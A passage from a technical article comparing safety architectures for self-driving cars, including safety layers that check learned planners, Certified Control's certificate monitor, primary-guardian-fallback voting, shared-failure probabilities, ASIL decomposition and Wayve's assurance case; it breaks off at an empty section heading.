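They then simulated 2,400 runs towards a stationary vehicle, from eight starting speeds and ten distances. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's list. At speeds below 17.7 m/s, the outcomes were identical to those of a car that braked from the start, which is the best any safety layer could do. Above that speed, there were more collisions than with braking from the start.

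### A backup for the detector, not for the planner

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes an oncoming car on a country road. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s each would close the 21 m of guaranteed range in about half a second.

A second reason this safety layer could not take over the D rating from a learned planner is that it intervenes only if the mission layer has missed an obstacle. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until the mission layer detects the deer, then releases the brakes even if the car then hits it, because the safety layer can't judge whether swerving would cause a worse crash. It also wouldn't brake if the planner pulled out in front of a detected oncoming motorcycle after misjudging its speed. To cover such planning errors, a team could feed the safety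 layer's obstacles into a trajectory checker such as Pek's, though that checker also needs speeds, lanes and traffic rules.

### Borrowing lane information from the network

*Perception Simplex* also brakes too often. Its safety layer has no lane information, so it may stop for a car parked safely beside the road. Only the learned layer detects lanes, and if a D(D) safety layer relied on that lane detector, the detector would normally have to meet ASIL D too.

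Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, argue that a safety layer can use some learned outputs without losing its guarantee. They draw the driving software as a graph, with an arrow wherever one function depends on another. A fault can travel along each arrow with some probability. The graph must have no loops, and every path must end at a single final function, such as the planner. Whether the safety layer may use an output depends on where it lies relative to the learned obstacle detector:

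- **Independent outputs are allowed.** No path of arrows connects the function with the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection is the example.
- **Upstream outputs are barred.** If a faulty preprocessing step made the network miss a lorry, and the safety layer used the same step, both could miss it.
- **Downstream outputs are excluded.** If the safety layer used the planner's output, for instance, information would run in a circle. The analysis covers a single pass through the software, so Bansal and colleagues leave such feedback to future work.

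With correct lanes, the safety layer still catches every obstacle that it caught before. The price appears when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car act dangerously, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous action is then:

| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
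|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| *Perception Simplex* | f₁ | 20% |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

The percentages are only an illustration, but they show that the added risk can be large. Bansal and colleagues, who call this risk marginal, answer that the guarantee never covered a double failure and that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway. They compare relying on lane detection to relying on the brakes. The comparison is weak, because engineers can develop brakes to ASIL D and nobody knows how to do that for a learned lane detector.

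The definition of "independent" is also looser than the one in ISO 26262. It rules out cascading failures but not common causes, which a dependent failure analysis would also have to look for. In the experiments, a single network, TransFuser++, produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, so they count as independent. Yet low sun could make the network misplace the lane and miss a lorry at the same time. The safety layer's lidar would detect the lorry, but the layer could assign it to the neighbouring lane and fail to brake.

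### Sixty runs in CARLA

With lane information, the safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator in daylight, with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded TransFuser++'s commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a stationary obstacle added. They ran each combination ten times.

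| | TransFuser++ alone | *Perception Simplex* | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Obstacle beside lane: average time if completed | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. The car stopped needlessly in nine runs out of ten without lane information and in three out of ten with it, which is still a lot for a parked obstacle that posed no danger. The obstacle was deliberately placed close to the lane, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

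The experiment does not measure how often TransFuser++ misses obstacles by itself, because the mistakes were artificial. It also did not include wrong lane information, the new weakness that the design introduces. The collisions in the first row were inevitable, because replayed commands do not change in response to anything.

In the new design, the safety layer can also send information back to the learned layer. When it rejects an action, it can send the obstacle's location and request another plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that fails too, so the exchange doesn't reduce safety as long as the check is sound and there is still time to brake. TransFuser++ can't accept such instructions, so Bansal and colleagues tested this with a different planner in nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs (74%), when the planner changed lanes early enough. No experiment has yet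 combined both directions of communication in one car.

The design still assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues consider it suitable for motorways with a barrier between opposing lanes, which excludes country roads.

### Certified Control: making the planner show its evidence

Chow and colleagues considered giving the checker a simplified perception system but decided it would not work. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Certified Control*, a later version of the paper. A checker needs to be verifiable, "tolerant" (it intervenes only when necessary) and "sensitive" (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions). They think a conventional checker can have only two of these properties.

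In snow, lidar beams bounce off the flakes, and a program that can tell flakes from obstacles is hard to verify. A simpler checker could brake whenever 10% of the points are too close, but it would miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, snow would keep stopping the car. Automatic emergency braking avoids needless stops but often brakes too late. RSS can avoid needless stops and still respond to real hazards, but it depends on perception that nobody can verify. The CARLA results partly support this argument. The analysable detector caught every obstacle in those runs but also stopped for harmless ones, and the fix relied partly on a neural network.

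Certified Control is based on the idea that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. The main driving software, which may include neural networks, selects sensor readings as evidence that its next action is safe and puts them in a "certificate" with that action. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. The lidar would sign each reading cryptographically, so the driving software could choose among readings but not alter or invent them.

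### A clear lane in four points

Suppose the car is to continue straight ahead. Every lidar point beyond the stopping distance shows that the straight line from the sensor to that point is free. If the free lines are close enough together, no large object can fit between them. The monitor therefore checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the whole lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a limit δ.

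If a lane is 3.6 m wide and δ is 0.9 m, a certificate row with points at 0.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.9 m from the left edge passes, because the gaps between points are 0.8 m and the outer points are within 0.9 m of the lane's edges. A car 1.8 m wide inside the stopping distance would have blocked at least one of the beams that reached these points, but a motorcycle 0.7 m wide could fit between two of them.

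Suppose it is snowing and the driving software removes the points it classifies as snowflakes. The monitor's check doesn't depend on how the software identifies them. If the software wrongly removes a point that came from a fallen branch, for example the point at 1.3 m, a gap of 1.6 m appears and the monitor rejects the certificate. Filtering too much can cause a needless stop, but it cannot hide an obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps.

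With the settings that Chow and colleagues chose, the method can rule out objects wider than 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, but only those wider than 90 cm at 96 m, which they give as the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that range it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. More points would close the gaps, but the certificate would be larger and take longer to check.

### Confetti, cables and 32 lines of code

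The researchers tested Certified Control on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor accepted certificates if the way was clear. When they hung up plastic cables to simulate branches and made the software filter them out by mistake, the monitor rejected the certificates. The researchers gave no error rates for these demonstrations.

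The stronger result is the monitor's small size. In the 2021 version, the monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificate has 2,162. The team wrote only 98 of those 2,162 lines and most of them come from two general-purpose libraries, but a verifier would have to verify the libraries too. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points. Few other checkers in the literature are as close to what an ASIL D assessor would want, although this one is written in Python and a real product would need a stricter language.

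They did not implement the signatures. In timing tests, a method based on a shared secret took 1.4 ms to sign and verify 100 points, while the common RSA method took 506 ms. The signature would also have to cover the time of measurement, because otherwise faulty software could resend an old scan of an empty road.

Certificates for lane markings proved harder. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong lane detections, though openpilot corrected them all within seconds. It also rejected correct lines when paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, which is too slow for a car. A further version uses lidar to confirm that the lines lie on the ground and not on something else, such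 as a sunlit concrete barrier. It accepts the driving software's calculation of the ground's position without proof, so that calculation must also be trusted.

### Moving traffic and end-to-end networks

A certificate describes the road at one moment, so it has to allow for how far other cars will move afterwards. On the country road, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m and five seconds to stop. An oncoming car at the same speed covers 100 m in that time, so a certificate for the oncoming lane would have to show 150 m of free road. At the angular spacing that Chow and colleagues used, the gaps at 150 m are about 1.4 m wide, narrow enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The monitor must also know which strip of road the planned path will cover, or the planner could submit evidence about its own lane while steering into the other one.

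Jackson and colleagues see end-to-end networks as a fundamental difficulty, because such a network goes from sensors to controls without giving reasons that could go into a certificate. This may be too pessimistic for a clear-lane certificate, since the program that built one in their experiment contained no machine learning. A similar program could probably run beside an end-to-end network and collect lidar points along whatever path the network proposes. It is harder to see what evidence could justify a decision to overtake.

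### What each design trusts

| Design | Must trust, besides the brakes | Can miss | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | All perception, the simple controller and the switch | Anything perception misses | Depend on the safety margin |
| *Perception Simplex* | Lidar and the obstacle detector | Low or approaching obstacles, and bad plans around detected ones | 9 of 10 runs past a nearby obstacle |
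| *Synergistic Simplex* | The same, plus learned lane detection | Also obstacles assigned to the wrong lane | 3 of 10 such runs |
| *Certified Control* | Lidar, the monitor and the position of the lane | Objects that fit between points, and approaching traffic | Whenever the software fails to build a good certificate; rate unknown |

For a D(D) + QM(D) split, *Certified Control* leaves the least software to verify, but it makes the car's ability to keep moving depend on the uncertified part. A bug in the driving software can stop the car on an empty motorway. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to halt a car whose code has failed, but admit that this is a problem when stopping is risky. A team would have to count these stops against the goal of not braking without cause. It would also need a fallback that can choose a safe place to stop, which a 32-line monitor cannot do.

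All three newer designs separate the software more than the sensors. The safety layer and the driving software can read the same lidar, so if spray or a dirty window blinds it, neither detects the obstacle. The Illinois papers assume that sensors work and leave sensor failures to other methods. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor. The certificate would then contain directions to measure in instead of lidar points, and the monitor would take the measurements itself. The monitor would remain just as simple, and a fault in the planner's lidar could no longer corrupt its measurements.

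## Primary, guardian and fallback: Kopetz's architecture and Mobileye's three-part system

Whichever of these checkers a team uses, something has to drive the car after the checker rejects a plan. The split into one part that drives and another that prevents accidents therefore needs a third requirement, which is to bring the car to a safe stop when the driving part has failed.

### Why a driverless car cannot just switch off

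Early pairs of planner and checker were fail-silent, like stability control. If the planner misbehaved, the checker shut both down (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021). A driverless car has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep driving safely after a failure, perhaps with reduced abilities.

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the car also can't just stop where it is, because it could be in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. It should reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing on the hard shoulder, and getting there takes steering, some perception and a plan.

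Suppose the checker rejects the learned planner's trajectory when the car on the country road is already halfway across the centre line. Switching the software off would leave the car rolling towards oncoming traffic, and braking alone would stop it in the wrong lane. The fallback therefore has to steer the car back into its own lane, which requires data on where that lane is.

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assigns ASIL D to the goal of following a safe trajectory when no driver is ready to step in. One of the layouts it compares pairs a QM path, which handles normal driving and comfort, with an ASIL D safety path that has its own simpler perception and planning and runs all the time, in "hot standby". Another keeps an ASIL D fallback in "cold standby" until a switch activates it. Cold standby saves computing power, but a path that isn't running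 can fail undetected. It also needs time to start, and at 20 m/s the vehicle travels 10 m during each half-second of delay.

### Kopetz's four subsystems

In 2020 the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed a complete architecture for a car that must keep driving after a failure. Wilfried Steiner explains it in TTTech Auto's article *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*. He suggests that a level 4 system should fail no more than about once in a hundred million hours, or once in ten thousand years. ISO 26262 sets the same limit for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D goal, but Steiner's figure also covers software. Individual chips and programs fail far more often than that, so the system has to survive the failure of any one part.

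The architecture has four parts:

- **The primary** produces the car's speed and direction in normal driving.
- **The fallback** produces its own version in every cycle, whether or not the car needs it.
- **The monitor** checks the output of both.
- **The decision system** forwards the primary's output if the monitor approves it, and otherwise the fallback's.

Kopetz assumes that the primary, the monitor and the fallback can each fail in any way, including by sending wrong output that looks plausible. If the primary fails, the monitor rejects its output and the fallback drives. If the monitor fails and approves everything, the primary is still working. If the monitor rejects everything, the decision system must still forward either the primary's or the fallback's output, and both are safe as long as nothing else has failed. A broken fallback does no harm while the primary works, and the monitor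 can detect the fault before the car needs the fallback.

Unlike the other subsystems, the decision system has no backup, so it consists of two units that can fail only in limited ways. Engineers can achieve this with lockstep processors, which compare their results at every step. TTTech Auto used model checking, in which a program works through every failure scenario in a model of the system, and found the architecture safe. This result covers the logic for when one subsystem takes over from another, but it doesn't establish that a working monitor will recognise a dangerous trajectory on a real road, which is the harder problem.

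TTTech Auto assigns no ASILs to the four parts, but the rules for splitting an ASIL D requirement imply some. If the learned primary is QM(D), the rest of the system must keep the car safe whatever the primary does. The monitor must catch any dangerous trajectory and the fallback must then drive safely, so both need D(D). The decision system, which switches between channels, also keeps ASIL D. With a B(D) + B(D) split, the monitor and the fallback could drop to ASIL B, but the learned primary would then need ASIL B too.

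### Two planners, two gates

Carnegie Mellon University had applied for a patent on a related design in January 2017, and received it as US 10,962,972 in March 2021. Koopman and colleagues assume that planning software may fail arbitrarily, "even maliciously". They therefore run two planners, a primary one and a "safing" one, whose task is to get the car out of trouble, for instance when a component fails. Each planner has a safety gate behind it, a high-integrity checker that engineers might build without machine learning. A selector then uses the first of these that it receives:

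1. the primary plan, if its gate has released it
2. the safing plan, if its gate has released it
3. a default output

The safing gate stores each plan that it approves. If the next plan is late or invalid, the gate checks whether the stored one still fits the car's current state and releases it if so, much as Pek's checker falls back on the manoeuvre from the previous cycle. The safing side also limits how fast the primary may accelerate, brake and change direction. This presumably keeps the car in a state from which the safing planner can take over.

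Here even the safing planner can be untrusted software, because its own gate stops dangerous plans. But a fallback has to be available as well as harmless, and the gate can't make the planner produce a good plan. For availability, the patent relies on the stored plan and the default output. Spieker and colleagues use a similar sequence in their arbitration graph: the last planned trajectory, then a fail-safe trajectory, then an emergency stop. They don't verify the emergency stop, because there is nothing left to switch to if it fails the check.

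### A simpler supervisor

Törngren and colleagues propose a "nominal channel" for normal driving and a simpler "safety supervisor" with its own perception and planning. The supervisor should use predictable algorithms based on explicit models, and it needs several manoeuvres, including an emergency stop and pulling over. They see three problems with running the main driving software twice instead: nobody can verify the second copy either, a shared weakness can make both fail, and if the team makes the copies different, it has to decide what to do when they disagree.

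The nominal channel handles careless drivers, flat tyres and any of its own errors that it can detect. The supervisor takes over if an error affects the part of the nominal channel that should have handled it. Törngren and colleagues want the supervisor to intervene only when necessary and never to miss a case, and doing both is hard for software that has to be simple.

If the supervisor fails, the car must also go to a minimal risk condition, since it has lost its backup. In a D(D) + QM(D) split, the unverified planner would then drive the car to the roadside unchecked. This is acceptable only if the drive is short and supervisor failures are rare.

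### Degrading in steps

A second fault can occur before the car has stopped. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found the search for a safe stopping place could take several minutes. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 hours has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing during a three-minute manoeuvre.

Fu and colleagues, from the chipmaker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology, propose a design with three channels. The nominal channel does the full driving task. The safety channel uses simpler algorithms and fewer sensors. The emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the car. A policy with four modes determines which channel drives, based on the system's health and the car's surroundings. The researchers chose this design over three full channels and a voter, as in the Boeing 777's flight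 controls, because they consider that arrangement too expensive for cars.

Low-integrity monitors check the driving software for late or implausible messages, and medium-integrity monitors check the processors and operating systems. Above them, a separate safety controller can steer the car to safety using its own sensors and network. Fu and colleagues described this behaviour in mCRL2, a formal specification language, wrote five safety requirements in mathematical logic and proved that the model meets them. The proof covers more combinations of faults than road tests ever could.

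The proof covers the switching but not whether each manoeuvre is safe where the car is. On the country road, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If the road begins to bend with a radius of 200 m and the emergency channel keeps the car going straight, the car stops about 6 m to the side of its lane. That is better than leaving a failed computer in control, but it would not satisfy the goal about oncoming traffic.

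Fu and colleagues suggest detecting planned collisions by comparing the nominal channel with the safety channel. This comparison can show that the two channels disagree, but not which one is wrong.

### When three systems disagree

Adding a third system allows a vote. Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar that each decide whether to brake, and each makes one mistake of either kind in 1,000 decisions. If their mistakes are independent, the choice of rule has a large effect:

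| The car brakes if | Needless braking | Missed braking |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor asks | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| at least two ask | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| all three ask | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, made the same point about the first rule in a January 2025 talk. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025), braking whenever any sensor triggers it triples the probability of needless braking. Since needless hard braking has its own safety goal, a team can't treat the first rule as the cautious choice. The majority rule does well at avoiding both missed braking and needless braking.

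But voting works only for yes-or-no questions. If one system proposes steering left, another right and the third straight on, no proposal has a majority. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of swerving left and swerving right around a stopped lorry is driving straight into it. Voting on the lane's location is also difficult, since three systems will almost never draw exactly the same line. Requiring the results only to be similar can stop the car too often. *The Safety Shell* (2023) criticises one voting architecture because different kinds of perception software disagree in many insignificant ways, and each disagreement can trigger the fallback and stop the car.

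### Mobileye's rule

Mobileye calls its three-part system Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF). *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 slide deck by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, states that the car uses the primary's output if the guardian finds it valid and the fallback's otherwise. The primary and the fallback can each propose a complete trajectory, but the guardian only judges the primary's, so the rule replaces an open question with a yes-or-no one about whether that trajectory is valid.

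For braking, PGF gives the same result as a majority vote. In an example from Mobileye, the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and the radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, whose output must match one of the other two.

The rule needs two failures to go wrong. Let p, g and f be the probabilities that the primary, guardian and fallback fail. The car follows a bad output in three cases:

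- The primary is wrong and the guardian approves it: p·g
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong: (1 − p)·g·f
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects it, but the fallback is wrong too: p·(1 − g)·f

If the failures are independent, these add up to

P = pg + pf + gf − 2pgf

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the same formula for a two-out-of-three vote. If each part fails with probability ε, the vote fails with probability close to 3ε², so Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe the error as of order ε².

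The formula uses one number for both of the guardian's errors, approving a bad trajectory and rejecting a good one. A real guardian would probably reject good trajectories more often than it approves bad ones. Suppose all the failure probabilities are 1 in 1,000, except that the guardian rejects 1 in 100 good trajectories. The probability of the second case then rises from 1 to 10 in a million, and the total from 3 to 12 in a million, because the car relies on its fallback more often. A fallback that can only stop would also stop the car for 1 in every 100 good trajectories. This may be why Mobileye makes its fallback a second self-driving system.

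PGF's guardian checks only the primary, whereas the monitor in Kopetz's architecture also checks the fallback. Without some other test, a broken fallback in PGF would go unnoticed until the guardian switched to it.

BMW kept the vote but uses it only to decide whether a situation is dangerous, and a separate planner decides how to respond. Its Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that a comfort channel combining all the sensors normally drives. Three other channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar, calculate safety constraints such as the distance to keep from other vehicles. If the car violates the constraints of two or more channels, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

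### Two requirements and four kinds of error

*A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (Shalev-Shwartz, Molnar et al., 2024) sets out Mobileye's wider approach. AEEmobility summarises it in *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*. The paper keeps Mobileye's two requirements, which are a failure rate no worse than that of human drivers and no unreasonable risks. Mobileye expresses the first as the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average driving time from one failure to the next.

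Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the first requirement is too weak on its own. Human statistics include drunk drivers and people who text at the wheel, and society also judges drivers by whether they were reckless. Shashua gives the example of a baby lying in the road. This happens so rarely that a car could ignore babies and still have an excellent MTBF, but nobody would accept such a car. By contrast, he counts two tyres going flat at once as a reasonable risk.

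As Driving Vision News reports, Mobileye sorts errors into four classes and has a method for each:

| Class | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | Misreading another driver's intentions | RSS |
| Identifiable errors | A broken sensor or corrupted memory | ISO 26262, including redundancy |
| Reproducible errors | Failing to react to a baby on the road | ISO 21448: remove the error if the risk is unreasonable |
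| "Black swans" | A rare AI error that nobody could predict | PGF |

PGF therefore deals mainly with the AI's mistakes, and Mobileye leaves ordinary faults to ISO 26262. This makes PGF a way to reduce the failure rate, not an argument for giving its parts lower ASILs.

Mobileye doesn't quantify the human benchmark in its account of the two requirements, and the slides don't give a measured failure rate for any of the three parts. But they use one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of a small failure probability, which is enough to show what the rule can achieve.

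### Three hours in a million

Suppose each part makes a dangerous error in 1 hour out of 1,000, independently of the others. Any two parts then fail in the same hour once in a million hours. There are three pairs, so about 3 hours in a million contain two failures. This is an upper limit on the number of dangerous hours, because the two failures may be forty minutes apart and harmless.

Now suppose that some of these errors have a shared cause, such as low sun, that defeats two parts at once. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of failures. If beta is 1%, the shared failures occur in 10 hours per million, more than three times as often as the independent coincidences:

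| Shared fraction | Shared failures per million hours | All system failures per million hours | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 330,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 250,000 hours |
| 1% | 10 | 13 | 77,000 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 102 | 9,800 hours |

If each part became ten times more reliable, coinciding independent failures would become a hundred times rarer, but shared failures only ten times rarer. Shared failures therefore make up a larger fraction of the total as the parts improve.

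TTTech Auto wants no more than one failure in a hundred million hours. Three parts that each fail once in 17,000 hours would meet that target if their failures were completely independent. If 1% of failures were shared, each part would have to run for about a million hours between failures, and testing a part that reliable would be nearly as hard as testing a whole car.

### Mobileye's case for separate sensors

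Carmakers commonly combine data from cameras, radar and lidar into one picture of the surroundings, which is called sensor fusion. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that this makes the sensors complementary but not redundant, because the car depends on a single picture. Mobileye instead built two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything that matters for driving and builds its own picture, which then goes through RSS separately. Shashua compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs, but a shared physical cause, such as water, could still disable both phones.

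Mobileye's second argument is about training. In a simplified mathematical model, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz compare one network trained on all the sensors with separate networks whose outputs are combined by voting. The camera is the hardest sensor to learn from, and learning from it alone takes a time T. They report that separate training easily reaches an error of order ε², while the single network stays at an error of ε for a time of T/ε, which is 1,000 times T if ε is 1 in 1,000.

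This happens because radar and lidar already give the right answer in nearly every example, so training offers little reward for learning to use the camera. But the model has only five binary inputs, and its sensor errors are assumed to be independent. It shows that the problem is possible, but doesn't establish that it occurs in large driving networks. Mobileye itself has a network that goes straight from sensors to control commands, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz accept as a redundant component with a low mean time between failures (MTBF).

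The largest practical benefit would be less testing. If the chance of missing an object is the product of the two channels' chances, as Mobileye claims, a team can test each channel to a much lower standard. Mobileye cites a need for tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. BMW's framework gives an example with a two-out-of-three vote, in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. A cautious estimate adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vote then fails in about 11 encounters in a million. Testing the complete system to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters instead of 1,000.

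All of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps in dark clothes in the rain, causes two of the three sensors to fail together. The true failure rate is then ten times higher than the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian, so it would probably miss the problem.

### Showing that learned parts fail independently

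To test its channels, Mobileye ran two development fleets, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. Data from these fleets can show how often each channel fails, but not how often both fail in the same scene, because the two fleets never encounter exactly the same scene. To measure joint failures, a team needs cars that run or record both channels together.

It also takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of camera failures are shared, a team would have to examine about 300 camera failures and find that none were shared. At one failure in 1,000 hours, that takes about 300,000 hours of driving. Testing directly that shared failures occur in fewer than 10 hours per million takes just as long. If a team has to prove independence by ordinary driving, using separate channels doesn't reduce the driving required.

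The alternative is to argue from the design and deliberately look for shared causes of failure. In the BMW framework's example, engineers train the radar, lidar and camera networks on independent datasets and check the training software for errors that could affect all three. They then re-enact rare scenes on a test track and measure how well each sensor performs in each type. According to the framework, different sensors can still share a weakness. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object.

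In Mobileye's braking example, that weakness would be enough to cause a crash. The camera detects a broken-down car and outputs a braking command. The radar, as guardian, misses the car and rejects the command. The lidar, as fallback, misses it too, so the camera is outvoted. Mobileye's 2020 design avoids this overlap by putting radar and lidar in the same channel. Similarly, if most of the AI models in *Connected Dependability Cage* have learned the same mistake, the voter excludes the one that hasn't. The design's fallback path without AI is the better protection, since it shares no training data with the models.

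Training labels could also link failures in the two channels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe using a large offline model to produce labels automatically, and training smaller networks to imitate a "teacher". If networks in both channels were trained from the same teacher, and it regularly misclassified overturned lorries as road surface, both could learn the same error despite using different sensors. A dependent failure analysis for learned parts would have to trace the source of the labels as well as the recordings.

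Törngren and colleagues note that the aviation guideline DO-178B discourages relying mainly on multiple, diverse versions of a program because their benefit is so hard to quantify. One of the questions TTTech (2021) listed for an industry working group was how to make AI components diverse in an acceptable way. The group later judged a combination of planner, checker and fallback the most suitable for highly automated driving. But its next topics still included how to argue that the parts are sufficiently independent, according to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024).

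### A low failure rate does not lower the ASIL

The working group also expects the three-part pattern to make ASIL decomposition easier, but BMW's experience suggests a limit. A valid decomposition requires each channel to meet the original requirement by itself. In BMW's example, a camera channel that misses one pedestrian in several hundred can't do that, which is why there are three channels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* concludes that each channel must keep the original ASIL, even though the vote prevents an error in any one channel from affecting the car.

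The two views are compatible if the parts differ in strength. The planner could be rated QM(D) if a verified checker and fallback could meet the goal whatever the planner did. Three learned channels that are each fairly good but safe only in combination would not justify that rating, however low their combined failure rate. In the BMW framework's worked example, avoiding a vehicle that partly blocks the lane is rated only ASIL B because the situation is rare enough to count as E2. Steering into oncoming traffic on a country road is rated ASIL D, so under the same reading every channel would have to meet ASIL D.

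The framework suggests that a revised standard could allow a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits combine. A team could then justify lower ratings for channels that are safe only together, but the industry would first have to agree on what to assume about shared failures.

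## Wayve's assurance case and redundant transformers: seeking safety inside the learned system

Extra channels, checkers and fallbacks cost money, and some developers doubt that they are worth it. Alex Kendall founded Wayve, a London company that sells carmakers a neural network that turns sensor data into driving. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall argued that hybrids of learned and rule-based software often combine the worst of both, or just add cost and complexity. Kendall wants a system that is functionally safe but still learns end to end.

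The evidence on hybrids is more favourable than that. The guard on TransFuser v6 slowed the car, but Mosaic caused fewer at-fault collisions than either of its planners alone. Still, if one network is to meet the safety goal alone, its makers need another way to show that it is safe. Researchers at Wayve and the University of Warwick have worked on how developers argue that a network is safe, while a group in Munich has worked on the network's structure.

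### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds one for AV2.0, Wayve's driving system, using a method called Assurance 2.0.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 from the older practice of linking claims to evidence through arguments. They added "side claims", which justify a step in the reasoning, and "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Developers have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This should push them to look for ways the car is unsafe instead of only collecting documents in its favour.

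On the country road, a developer might claim that the car overtakes only when the oncoming lane will stay clear long enough, and offer thousands of simulated overtakes as evidence. One defeater would be that the simulations contained few fast motorcycles. The developer could then run more tests, forbid overtaking on such roads or accept the risk in writing.

In Assurance 2.0, "decomposition" means breaking a claim into sub-claims that must all hold. An ASIL decomposition instead requires two elements that can each prevent the hazard alone. Dividing an argument into 150 parts therefore adds no redundancy to the car and does not lower any ASIL.

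### From "acceptably safe" to a test manager's CV

The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace it with the more concrete claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument at three levels:

1. **Phase:** requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
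2. **Stage within a phase:** for example test planning or change management, with 15 stages in all.
3. **Factor within a stage:** people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment. "Materials" here includes datasets, requirements and test results.

The factors come from a checklist that manufacturers use to trace the causes of defects. A sixth factor, measurement, is used to assess the evidence for the other five. Each of the 15 stages has one subcase for each of the five factors and another for that factor's measurement, giving at least 150 subcases in total.

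None of these levels corresponds to steering, braking or giving way. That suits an end-to-end network, which has no separate steering or braking module to argue about. One branch runs as follows:

- The vehicle is acceptably safe.
- It meets all its requirements.
- The test planning is appropriate.
- The personnel responsible for test planning are appropriate.
- Evidence: the test manager's CV.
- Measurement: a report confirming that the test manager is suitably qualified and experienced.

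For that report, assessors use interviews or workshops to check whether the manager has a relevant degree, a record of testing complex systems and an understanding of end-to-end AI. These checks matter because a poor test plan can leave a whole class of roads untested. But the branch ends with no information about how the car drives, and a well-qualified manager could still approve a network that misjudges motorcycles.

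### What the Wayve case contains

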